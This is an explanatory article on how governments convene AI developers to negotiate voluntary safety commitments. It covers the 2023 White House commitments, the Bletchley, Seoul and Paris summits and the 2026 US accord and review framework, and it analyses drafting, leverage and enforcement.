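# How governments convene AI developers to negotiate voluntary safety commitments

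## What is a government-convened negotiation of voluntary AI safety commitments?

In a government-convened negotiation of voluntary AI safety commitments, a government brings competing AI developers together, and they publicly promise to follow safety practices that no statute requires. The convener is the government or official who invites the parties, sets the timetable and hosts the signing. Most of the parties are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The commitments typically cover testing before release, security against theft and public reporting.

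The best-known early case dates from 21 July 2023, when President Biden met with seven companies at the White House. His administration announced in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that it had "secured" their commitments. Other governments, and a second American administration with very different views on regulation, have since held the same kind of negotiation.

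### How it differs from company policies, industry codes and statutes

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. A company can write and change this policy on its own, but a government-convened commitment may also require it to publish one. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that sixteen companies promised at the summit to publish safety frameworks before the next summit.

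Companies can also write a code among themselves. According to the law firm Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum after the White House announcement of July 2023, as an industry body whose aims include developing best practices. The members of such a body choose one another and decide what the code says, without a government official setting the timing.

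A statute, by contrast, binds companies whether or not they agree to it. Developers can lobby against a bill, but the legislature settles the text, and they cannot opt out once it becomes law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI falls between a voluntary commitment and a statute, since signing is voluntary but the code helps companies meet duties that the EU's AI Act already imposes.

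Some cases fall near the edge of the definition. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies, the last of them Elon Musk's, agreed with the Trump administration to share early versions of their models for government evaluation. These are testing agreements with a government agency rather than a shared list of promises to the public. The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 have a common text, but King Charles III invited the parties and a nonprofit, the Ditchley Foundation, wrote the draft. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* nevertheless credits the UK. On a strict reading, the principles fall outside the definition because a monarch is not a government, though the talks proceeded much as government-convened ones do.

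### From invitation to follow-up

The government begins by choosing which companies to invite. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI; by July the White House had added Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. Invited companies get a chance to influence the text that excluded companies lack. In August 2026 the White House showed selected companies a framework for government review of new models before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that a variety of smaller companies attended alongside Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, drawing on reporting by Semafor, wrote that the administration had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Both accounts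 could be true if only a few small firms attended.

The companies decide whether to attend and whom to send, and those decisions can delay a signing. According to some reports relayed by Gizmodo, the White House postponed a signing in May 2026 because leading chief executives could not come and would have sent lower-level executives.

Next, someone circulates a draft. The convener can write it or leave the job to someone else, and whoever does it is the drafter. Administration officials developed the review framework of August 2026. For the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, the drafter was reportedly Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, broke that story. In a later summary of the reporting, Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*,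 added that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials helped to shape the text before the meeting. ("Super intelligence" in the title is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out.)

Companies then press for changes, often separately and in private, and whoever holds the draft decides which to accept. Details of this stage rarely become public, but some did in 2026. An early draft of Trump's executive order on frontier models gave the government up to 90 days of access before a release. Companies wanted 14, and the order that Trump signed in June allowed up to 30, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The limit therefore moved nearly four fifths of the way from the draft's figure to the companies'. That is only a rough measure of the companies' influence, since either side may have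 opened with a figure it never expected to get.

The government usually sets the deadline by tying it to an event, such as a summit attended by ministers or a White House lunch covered by the press. The Seoul signatories had until the next summit, in France, to publish their safety frameworks. Trump's June order gave officials 60 days for the review framework. Companies cannot easily move such dates, but they can hold off agreeing as a deadline approaches, and a government that has already announced a ceremony may then concede more to get a signature.

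The government chooses the setting and writes the announcement, which helps to explain why the 2023 fact sheet presents the commitments as an achievement of the Biden administration. Each company decides whether to sign, and attending does not oblige it to do so. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD among those who attended the September meeting but did not sign.

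Any deadlines for a general promise are set during follow-up. The Accord had no timeline, but on 3 December 2026 administration officials met the signatories and announced some milestones, CNA (2026) reported. Each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The government decides whether to hold such meetings and what to publish about them, but the companies decide much of the substance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. In 2023, the journalists O'Brien and Miller similarly found that some of that year's commitments called for outside oversight without naming who would audit the technology.

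### The main episodes, 2023 to 2026

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The table includes Seoul and New Delhi, where developers endorsed a common list of commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that in New Delhi the Indian government announced two voluntary commitments that Indian and global companies had endorsed. These are separate from the New Delhi Declaration, which 89 countries and international organizations supported, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. The August 2026 review framework has no public list of participants, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. A dash in the table means that the named source does not give the drafter or number.

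| Date | Text | Convener | Drafter | Company signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Biden administration | – | 7 | White House |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | UK and South Korean governments | – | 16 | UK and Republic of Korea governments |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Indian government | – | – | Fortune |
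| August 2026 | Framework for review before release (unpublished) | Trump administration | Administration officials | No public list | Nolan |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Trump administration | Zuckerberg, reportedly, with help from Huang and officials | 6 | Stan |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | King Charles III | Ditchley Foundation | At least 5 | LaCasse |

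### Why governments choose this route

The most obvious reason to seek voluntary commitments is speed. The idea for the Accord came out of a conversation at a state dinner for China's president, and six companies had signed by the end of the following week, faster than most legislatures could hold a first hearing.

A head of government can also convene executives without winning a vote in the legislature. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments that took effect at once, but on legislation it could only say that it would pursue a bipartisan bill. A shortage of votes explains less of the preference for voluntary commitments in 2026. AI regulation does divide Trump's supporters, as Fortune (2026) describes in a report on his retreat from the May signing, but Trump himself has resisted new AI rules, and a voluntary text appeals to a convener with that view partly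 because it is not a law.

Governments also depend on what the companies know. A Semafor column, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, argues that the private sector has studied AI safety far more than government has and knows far more about it. Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the insurance firm Cowbell, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* that the government is not equipped to oversee frontier models on its own. This dependence is not total, since the June order requires three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, to build a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify for review. But the agencies still need developers to hand over the models, and developers can refuse because the scheme is voluntary.

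Governments also seek voluntary commitments at international summits because no single legislature governs all the developers involved. The Seoul signatories included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China.

### Unequal parties

Companies in the same negotiation may want different things. A large developer has lawyers and policy staff to work on a draft, and often has direct contact with the officials responsible for it. A small one may be the last to learn the terms. Smaller and open-source labs told Nolan they feared the review framework could steer the market towards the biggest firms' closed models. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. Some observers thought this would help their developers, who would face fewer hurdles, while others thought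 it would hurt them because customers might prefer a government-approved model.

Chip makers have different interests. The Accord's controls apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, whereas Nvidia earns most of its money by selling processors to those companies. A rule that slows model releases might affect Nvidia only indirectly, through demand for chips. Huang nevertheless signed and helped gather support among the other guests.

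Developers also disagree about how strict the rules should be. In May 2026, Musk, Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks persuaded the White House to put the executive order on hold, while OpenAI supported the order, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Semafor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, have both pushed for government guardrails, according to the Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Any text that all the developers can sign will probably be close to what the most reluctant will accept, unless the convener can impose serious consequences for refusing.

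### No-deal outcomes and leverage

A party's no-deal outcome is what it expects to happen if the talks fail. Leverage is a party's power to change the text of the commitments. It grows as the party's own no-deal outcome improves and as the other parties need its signature more.

Suppose three households share a building with a leaking roof, and the builder will start only when all three have signed the contract. If they can't agree, the top-floor household faces a ruined ceiling, while the ground-floor household, which is still dry, loses nothing for now. The ground-floor household can therefore hold out for paying a tenth of the bill instead of a third, and the others may well agree because they can't start without it. Then the city warns that if the roof still leaks in spring, it will order the repair and charge each household a third. Without a deal, the ground-floor household would now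 pay a third instead of nothing, so an offer to let it pay a quarter looks reasonable.

In AI negotiations, the regulatory threat is the perceived chance that refusing or breaking a voluntary deal will bring binding rules. Biden's administration announced an executive order and a push for legislation on the day the companies made their commitments. A convener who opposes new rules poses a weaker regulatory threat but may have other means of pressure. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the US government subjected two of Anthropic's models to export controls and effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. This gave other developers reason to reconsider what might happen if they didn't cooperate.

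The builder's insistence on all three signatures also gives each signer leverage. Similarly, if the convener wants to present an agreement of the whole industry, each of the largest developers can seriously undermine it by staying away. A small developer has almost no leverage, even if it would lose nothing should the talks fail, because the ceremony can go ahead without it.

### A first step towards law, or a substitute for it

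People who follow these negotiations disagree most about whether they bring legislation closer. Those who see them as a first step toward it can cite statements by conveners and signatories. The Biden administration called its commitments "a critical step" and promised further action. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was "a start". Its signatories also accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The case for this view is also partly practical, because a company that has already hired an auditor has less to lose from a law requiring one, and legislators can borrow provisions that companies have tried out.

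Critics fear that voluntary commitments relieve pressure that would otherwise lead to a law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, read the Accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the secrecy of the review framework, arguing that the public cannot be sure companies are following rules that only the companies have read.

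Some opponents of regulation have the opposite worry. Sacks reportedly warned Trump that a later administration could easily make voluntary vetting mandatory. Supporters of the first-step view expect much the same thing but welcome it. How plausible this forecast is depends heavily on the convener. It was more plausible in 2023, when the White House said it wanted legislation, than in September 2026, when the Accord mentioned a possible law but gave no date, and the president who signed it was arguing against new rules.

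## How did the White House obtain the first commitments in 2023?

The Biden administration obtained a list of eight commitments from seven companies eleven weeks after meeting with four chief executives. Its officials presented the list as a prelude to binding rules, so the episode is a fair test of whether voluntary promises lead towards law. They put much less on record about who wrote the text and what the companies changed in it.

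### From the May meeting to the July ceremony

Officials pressed for particular measures before the chief executives came to the White House. In April 2023 Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies to discuss cybersecurity. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, she urged them to consider watermarking, which embeds a signal in AI-generated content so that people or software can recognise it. Watermarking became one of the eight commitments three months later, so that commitment may well have begun as an official's request.

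On 4 May Vice President Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Biden dropped by. They discussed openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate their safety, and security against attackers (White House, 2023). The July commitments address all three, through public reports, adversarial testing and protection against theft, but the official summary of the May meeting does not mention voluntary commitments. The chief executives agreed that safeguards needed more work and promised to keep engaging with the administration. The White House then hosted another meeting, on cybersecurity threats, at the companies' request.

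By early June the two sides were working on a text. On 9 June, Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) quoted Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, as saying in a podcast interview that officials were working on commitments "right now". Later that month, Diamond's *From ChatGPT to executive orders* described Zients's office as steering the administration's AI work, with senior officials meeting two or three times a week. According to both reports, the commitments would cover privacy. The final text barely deals with privacy, except as a subject for research and a general aim, which suggests either that the emphasis shifted during the talks or that "privacy" was an imprecise label from the start.

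Only one of the four chief executives who came in May 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, returned for the ceremony on 21 July. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sent other senior executives. The White House went ahead anyway, whereas in May 2026 it reportedly chose to postpone.

### Who wrote the text?

Most accounts give the White House the leading role. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told FedScoop that he welcomed a "White House-led process". Gulf News reported on a draft that circulated just before the ceremony and called it a White House document. OpenAI reprinted the list in *Moving AI governance forward* and credited the White House with the original publication, though that doesn't show who wrote it.

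Ben Buchanan, whom Biden named special adviser on AI in June 2023, later described a larger role for the companies. In a podcast transcript from the Washington AI Network (2024), he said that officials raised the need for commitments in May and "then worked with them on those commitments", and that the companies came back with the result in July. His account is consistent with officials writing the draft and taking comments, or with the companies writing much of it themselves. None of these sources identifies who wrote the first draft or any sentence that a company had removed.

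According to Gulf News, the draft covered the most powerful existing models as well as more capable future ones, but the final text applies its model-specific promises only to models more powerful than those available at the time. If the report described the draft accurately, the companies gained a substantial concession in the last days, because the change exempted every model then on the market from those promises. This is weak evidence, though, because the reporters may have paraphrased loosely.

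Officials have said little about what the companies resisted. In August 2023 an interviewer asked Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, which commitments had been harder to get. She named none and answered that market realities constrain how far individual companies can go (Fortune, *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be*, 2023). Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) attributed the commitments to "months of behind-the-scenes lobbying" without saying who had lobbied whom.

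### The eight commitments

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House's full text of the July commitments, groups them under safety, security and trust. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails or how people could misuse it. Model weights are a model's trained parameters.

| Heading | What the companies promised | What the text leaves open |
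|---|---|---|
| Safety | Red-team models for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers | Which tests to run, and what result is good enough |
| Safety | Work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments | What to share, and when |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders | What counts as "appropriately secure" |
| Security | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | The size of the rewards; an existing programme can suffice |
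| Trust | Develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images | The technical standard and the date |
| Trust | Publish reports on what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | How detailed the reports must be |
| Trust | Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and privacy | How much to spend |
| Trust | Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer | Nearly everything |

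Some of these promises are definite enough for an outsider to check. The companies "commit to publish reports" for every significant new public release within scope, and outsiders can see whether a report exists. The companies also commit to setting up rewards for people who find flaws. The promise to limit access to model weights to staff whose jobs require it is just as definite, but only the company can easily check whether it complies.

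Other commitments are worded much more weakly. Companies "work toward" sharing information, and the forum they agree to join "can" help them do so. They "commit generally" to empowering their safety teams. The watermarking promise covers only systems introduced after a company has developed its watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one, so a slow developer can postpone its own obligation. The promise also excludes text. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the list item by item in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) and found no common set of tests and no precise watermarking standard.

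The fact sheet and the commitments describe outside testing differently. The fact sheet said that testing would take place before release and be carried out "in part by independent experts". The commitments call for "drawing on independent domain experts" for major public releases, but that item does not state that testing must come before release. A company could satisfy either wording by hiring a few specialists of its choice for a small share of the work and deciding how much of the system they saw. Bloomberg Government pointed out that companies could release models without the consent of any outside group, and that they had to report risks such as bias but not eliminate them.

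### Which models the promises covered

A scope clause also limits any commitment that mentions particular models to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists existing models that a new one had to surpass, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. The seven companies therefore did not have to red-team or publicly report on models already on the market. Commitments that mention no particular model, such as research on bias, are not limited in this way.

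Concentrating on new models made some sense, because existing ones had already shown some of their faults in public use and a stronger model might bring unfamiliar dangers. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, called the explicit focus on frontier models notable. But the clause exempted signatories whose new models were weaker than the existing frontier. If Amazon's next model was less capable than GPT-4, Amazon could release it without the testing that OpenAI had promised for GPT-4's successor.

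The text also does not specify how to compare models "overall" or who decides. The word "current" is ambiguous too. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold is fixed and nearly every later flagship model exceeds it. If the frontier moves with each release, only a model that beats all its rivals is covered. The list of named models supports the first reading, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, took the clause to mean the next generation of models.

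### The second round in September

On 12 September Zients and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, hosted eight more companies: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. This round added signatories but no new commitments, although Zients had spoken in July of working out a "next round of commitments" as the technology changed. The eight commitments kept their order and most of their wording. The later companies had to decide whether to join a text that the first seven had largely settled.

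They signed a revised text, however. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares a new model with the signatory's own most advanced model, whereas the July version compared it with the industry's. Under the July clause, the testing and reporting promises would have meant little to a business-software company such as Salesforce, which had no obvious prospect of overtaking GPT-4. The new clause made the promises meaningful for such companies, but it also created an odd disparity. Cohere would have to red-team a new model that surpassed its own best, even if it was weaker than GPT-4, while Meta, under the July text, would not.

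Other changes loosened the text. A new sentence recognises that companies' responsibilities differ with their role in developing AI. The list of dangers to test for now applies "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Red-teaming and information-sharing must also be consistent with privacy laws and contractual obligations, which would suit companies that handle business customers' data. The new signatories may have asked for this qualification, or officials may have anticipated the need for it. Either way, the new signatories got adjusted terms, though the list of promises did not change.

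By September, a company that did not sign would also be missing from a list that already included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Buchanan still counted fifteen signatories in June 2024, and Apple reportedly joined the next month.

### What critics said, and what the administration answered

Improve the News' *Leading tech firms agree to White House AI safeguards* summarised one complaint about the process, without naming a critic, that a vague closed-door meeting with executives was not enough and the public should have a say. The administration had also consulted twenty foreign governments on the commitments, and Biden met experts in June and Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July. But the White House described Harris's meeting as a discussion of AI's risks, and nothing in its account indicates that those leaders saw a draft, so the complaint looks fair at least with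 regard to the drafting.

Critics also doubted that the promises would change much. A New York Times report, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, called the rules "largely the lowest common denominator" and cited experts who said the companies already followed them. A White House official partly disputed this, telling reporters that some commitments would change the status quo. Microsoft's position supports the newspaper's description. On the day of the ceremony, the company backed licensing for highly capable models (O'Brien and Miller, 2023, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*), which goes far beyond the shared commitments. Smaller competitors, however, worried that costly regulation would favour the leading companies.

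The text names no auditor and sets no penalty. James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media said that many technology companies had failed to keep earlier voluntary pledges. Paul Barrett of New York University argued that Congress had to legislate promptly because nobody could enforce the new ones. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the Federal Trade Commission might be able to enforce them, since it can act against companies that deceive the public, but that power came from existing law, not the new text.

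Administration officials largely accepted this point. In June one told Diamond that the government would use "appropriate methods" to hold companies to their promises. On the day of the ceremony Zients promised to use "every lever", but Michigan Public (2023) noted that there was no exact outline for holding companies accountable. Zients told Axios (2023) that officials needed legislation to gain regulatory authority and to "hardwire these actions so that they're enduring". In its September announcement, the administration called the commitments "an important bridge to government action", meaning an executive order and a law.

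### What became of the order and the law

Biden signed the executive order in October 2023 (ABC News, *Top AI business leaders meet with Biden administration*), about three months after the first ceremony. It used the Defense Production Act, which Buchanan described as a wartime authority, to require developers to give the government detailed safety-test information before releasing their models. The voluntary commitments had called only for public reports, whose contents each company could largely decide. Buchanan stressed that the order did not limit what companies could develop. The order also led to a US AI Safety Institute, whose guidance on testing was to inform the government's questions to developers.

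In *International AI Policy* (2024), a December 2024 interview published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Buchanan said that the administration had finished all the tasks in the order on time, but conceded that the government had "very little control over what companies put out". His interviewer pointed out that Trump's platform called for revoking the order, but Buchanan expected far more continuity than change. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, after less than fifteen months in force.

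Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that federal AI safeguards remained stalled in Congress, while Trump's White House pressed Republican state lawmakers to change their AI bills. The 2023 plan to move from voluntary commitments to binding rules had relied on a president who wanted those rules and a Congress willing to pass them, and the companies' signatures did not secure either.

The commitments have formally outlasted the order. The companies said they "intend" them to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force, and Congress had not met that condition by April 2026. But the text does not specify whose regulations count, so a signatory could argue that the European Union's AI Act had already ended its commitments.

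## What did the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi get developers to promise?

The AI summits got developers to publish their safety policies in 2023, to set limits on acceptable risk in 2024 and to share evidence on how people use AI in 2026. British ministers announced in 2023 that companies would also let governments test new models before release, but that promise is hard to find in writing. The summits change hosts, so the government that negotiates a promise is usually no longer the host when the promise falls due.

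### Bletchley: a menu and seven replies

In September 2023, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park in November. The companies replied on 27 October, and the same day the UK Government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of good practices in nine areas. Six repeat subjects from the White House commitments of July, such as red-teaming and protecting model weights. The other three are monitoring misuse, checking training data and "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance how much danger it will tolerate in a model, which safeguards it will add at each level of danger and when it will pause.

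Officials called the list a "potential menu" and recommended no particular combination. Each company could answer in its own words and skip practices it disliked, so the exercise was less demanding than a common text would have been. But outsiders could still compare the answers with the list. In an assessment published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, fifteen academics and other specialists scored six companies against its 42 practices. No company met more than 82% of them, and several met far fewer. The scores reflect what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they did.

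The UK Government's pages differ slightly on which companies replied. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The page that collects the policies also includes one from Inflection.

Donelan explained her thinking to MPs that December, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). She had wanted people to compare the companies, hoping this would push them all to raise their standards, and by then she was calling on every company to adopt responsible capability scaling as a minimum. She also told the committee that a British law takes about a year to pass, while the next models were due within six months. Her government planned no AI bill in that session of Parliament, and because the threat of regulation was so weak, she had to rely largely on publicity.

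Some of those invited thought the companies had too much say. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, spoke of "complete industry capture" in TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023). She meant the whole summit, but the list gives her complaint some support. Officials had consulted companies throughout the process of preparing the list, and some developers already followed the practices on it, so those companies helped set the standard by which others would judge them.

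### Did the companies promise access before release?

The testing promise dates from May 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree to let British officials test the company's latest models before release. In June he announced that the three had committed to "early or priority access". His officials had negotiated that phrase with the companies but had not settled what it meant in practice.

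British officials then asked for the model weights, which would have allowed much deeper tests than chatting with a model. The companies would not consider it, because they had spent heavily on protecting the weights from theft and other governments would ask for the same access. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. The two sides compromised on confidentiality. The companies agreed not to log the government's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Britain had little leverage in these talks because, without a deal, its testing body would have had no unreleased models to test.

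At Bletchley on 2 November, Sunak announced a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would work together to test models before and after release (UK Government, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*). TIME reported that he did not explain how this differed from the June promise, and UKTN (2023) could not establish whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

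The statement behind the announcement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much more cautious. It lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies (counting Google and its subsidiary DeepMind separately) as having "recognised the importance" of working together on tests. It makes developers responsible for safety testing and gives governments a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place. It contains no promise by any company to hand over a model. The governments' role also concerns models "developed within their countries", which in Britain's case meant mainly DeepMind's. An American developer could have accepted the whole statement without taking on any obligation to the new British AI Safety Institute.

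By early 2024, the two sides were describing the agreement differently. In February, China Daily relayed a Financial Times report in which unnamed people close to the companies said the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a release because of the institute's tests, and urged the institute to work faster. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, replied on LinkedIn that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". In April, Politico reported that three of the four developers that had agreed to give access had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) called the reported problems "a major concern" if accurate, and the MPs asked the government to confirm which models it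 had tested before release, according to Computer Weekly.

Hogarth was defending the principle of testing, while the companies' anonymous defenders were denying any duty to act on the results, so they did not quite contradict each other. But it was unclear who had promised what. TIME counted three companies in the June deal. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* names four (Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic) and dates their promise to before the summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* credits eight companies with agreeing at Bletchley to deepen access. The most likely explanation for the different counts is that the parties never published a text in which named companies promised access.

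The competing claims about whether companies kept their promises are fairly consistent. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, wrote in 2024 that it had tested one frontier model before release and that leading companies had shown "real engagement". TIME later identified three models the institute had tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The last two came out after Politico's report. If Gemini Ultra was the only model tested by then, both the institute's claim and Politico's count of three holdouts were correct.

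Access improved, but the companies set the terms. In January 2025 the government was still negotiating access agreements, according to the law firm Wiggin. A minister said later that year that more than 30 models had been tested since 2023, counting tests done after release (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When an MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given access to their latest models, the same minister declined to answer, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities but gave the British institute access. No other government body outside the United States received it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

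The promise was badly documented, but a good deal of testing still followed, probably more because of the institute's skill than because of the promise. The institute had recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind and could give developers useful information. But it also had a reason to be tactful about current models, because it needed developers to invite it to test the next ones. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that it wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

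### Seoul: limits that each company sets for itself

The next summit, in Seoul, produced a common text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK and Republic of Korea governments announced it on 21 May 2024, the summit's opening day, and grouped the promises under three outcomes.

The first promise is to identify, assess and manage the risks of frontier models. Each company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it chose them. It must also describe its safeguards and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or deploy the model.

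Suppose a company decides it would be intolerable for a model to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. It then has to test its models for that ability, track how close they are to it and add safeguards, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests. If no safeguard reduces the risk enough, the company has to not release the model and perhaps stop developing it. A rival could set a higher threshold, at substantial help to a trained biologist, and release a similar model without breaking its commitment.

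The second outcome is accountability, for which companies promise to assign named roles and enough resources to keeping the first set of promises. The third is transparency, for which they promise to publish how they carry out the commitments, except where doing so would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

Neither government's announcement describes how the commitments were drafted, but the text offers some clues. Its central ideas had appeared seven months earlier in the British list for Bletchley. Companies had begun to publish policies of this kind in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation nonprofit METR. A few developers' own policies thus shaped the British list, which in turn shaped the promise made by sixteen companies, though some things changed along the way.

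| Subject | British list, October 2023 (suggestions) | Seoul text, May 2024 (promises) |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Precise enough for different observers to agree on whether a model has reached one | Chosen by the company, with an explanation and examples |
| Telling governments | When a model reaches a threshold, and again before release | Share details too sensitive to publish with trusted parties, such as the home government, "as appropriate" |
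| Stopping | Prepare to pause if the agreed safeguards are missing | Do not develop or deploy if safeguards cannot keep risks below the threshold |
| Outside checks | External verification, for example by independent audit | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" |

The promise to stop became firmer, while the other three items became looser. This is roughly what one would expect when suggestions turn into promises that sixteen companies have to accept. A company can more easily accept a strict rule about stopping if it also decides when the rule applies. The two governments could have used Seoul, a month after Politico's report on missing access, to write down the testing promise from Bletchley. Instead, the text only obliges a company to explain how, "if at all", governments are involved in assessing its models, so a company may answer that they are not involved.

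### How the list of signatories grew

No Chinese or Gulf company appears among the participants in the Bletchley testing statement. The Seoul list added Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK Government presented this geographic spread as a world first. In *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the law firm Freshfields described the combination of American and Chinese companies as especially significant, given how differently the two countries regulate technology.

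British and Korean officials have disclosed little about how they recruited these companies, but the wording of the commitments probably helped. Where the text calls for government involvement, it refers to each company's home government, so Zhipu.ai could sign without agreeing to answer to London or Washington. This also weakens the result, because no single government is entitled to see how all sixteen companies are keeping the promise they share.

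Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. The official page records the last additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Joining late was easier in one respect, because the newcomers accepted a finished text, but it left them very little time to publish a safety framework by the deadline.

### Paris: a deadline without its authors

At Bletchley, Britain had announced that France would host a summit a year later, in November 2024. That summit, which was also the deadline for the Seoul safety frameworks, took place in February 2025. Because the deadline was tied to the summit, it depended on a date controlled by the French government, which was not one of the two governments that had announced the commitments.

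Even so, the date of the Paris summit influenced developers. Meta published its framework a week before the summit opened, and METR later counted twelve companies with published policies. Those twelve had policies to present in Paris, but nobody there was responsible for examining them.

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment, jobs and AI in the public interest. The Paris declaration praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but did not address which companies had kept them. Britain and the United States declined to sign it. The summit produced no new common list of safety promises for frontier developers, so the Seoul commitments remained the latest.

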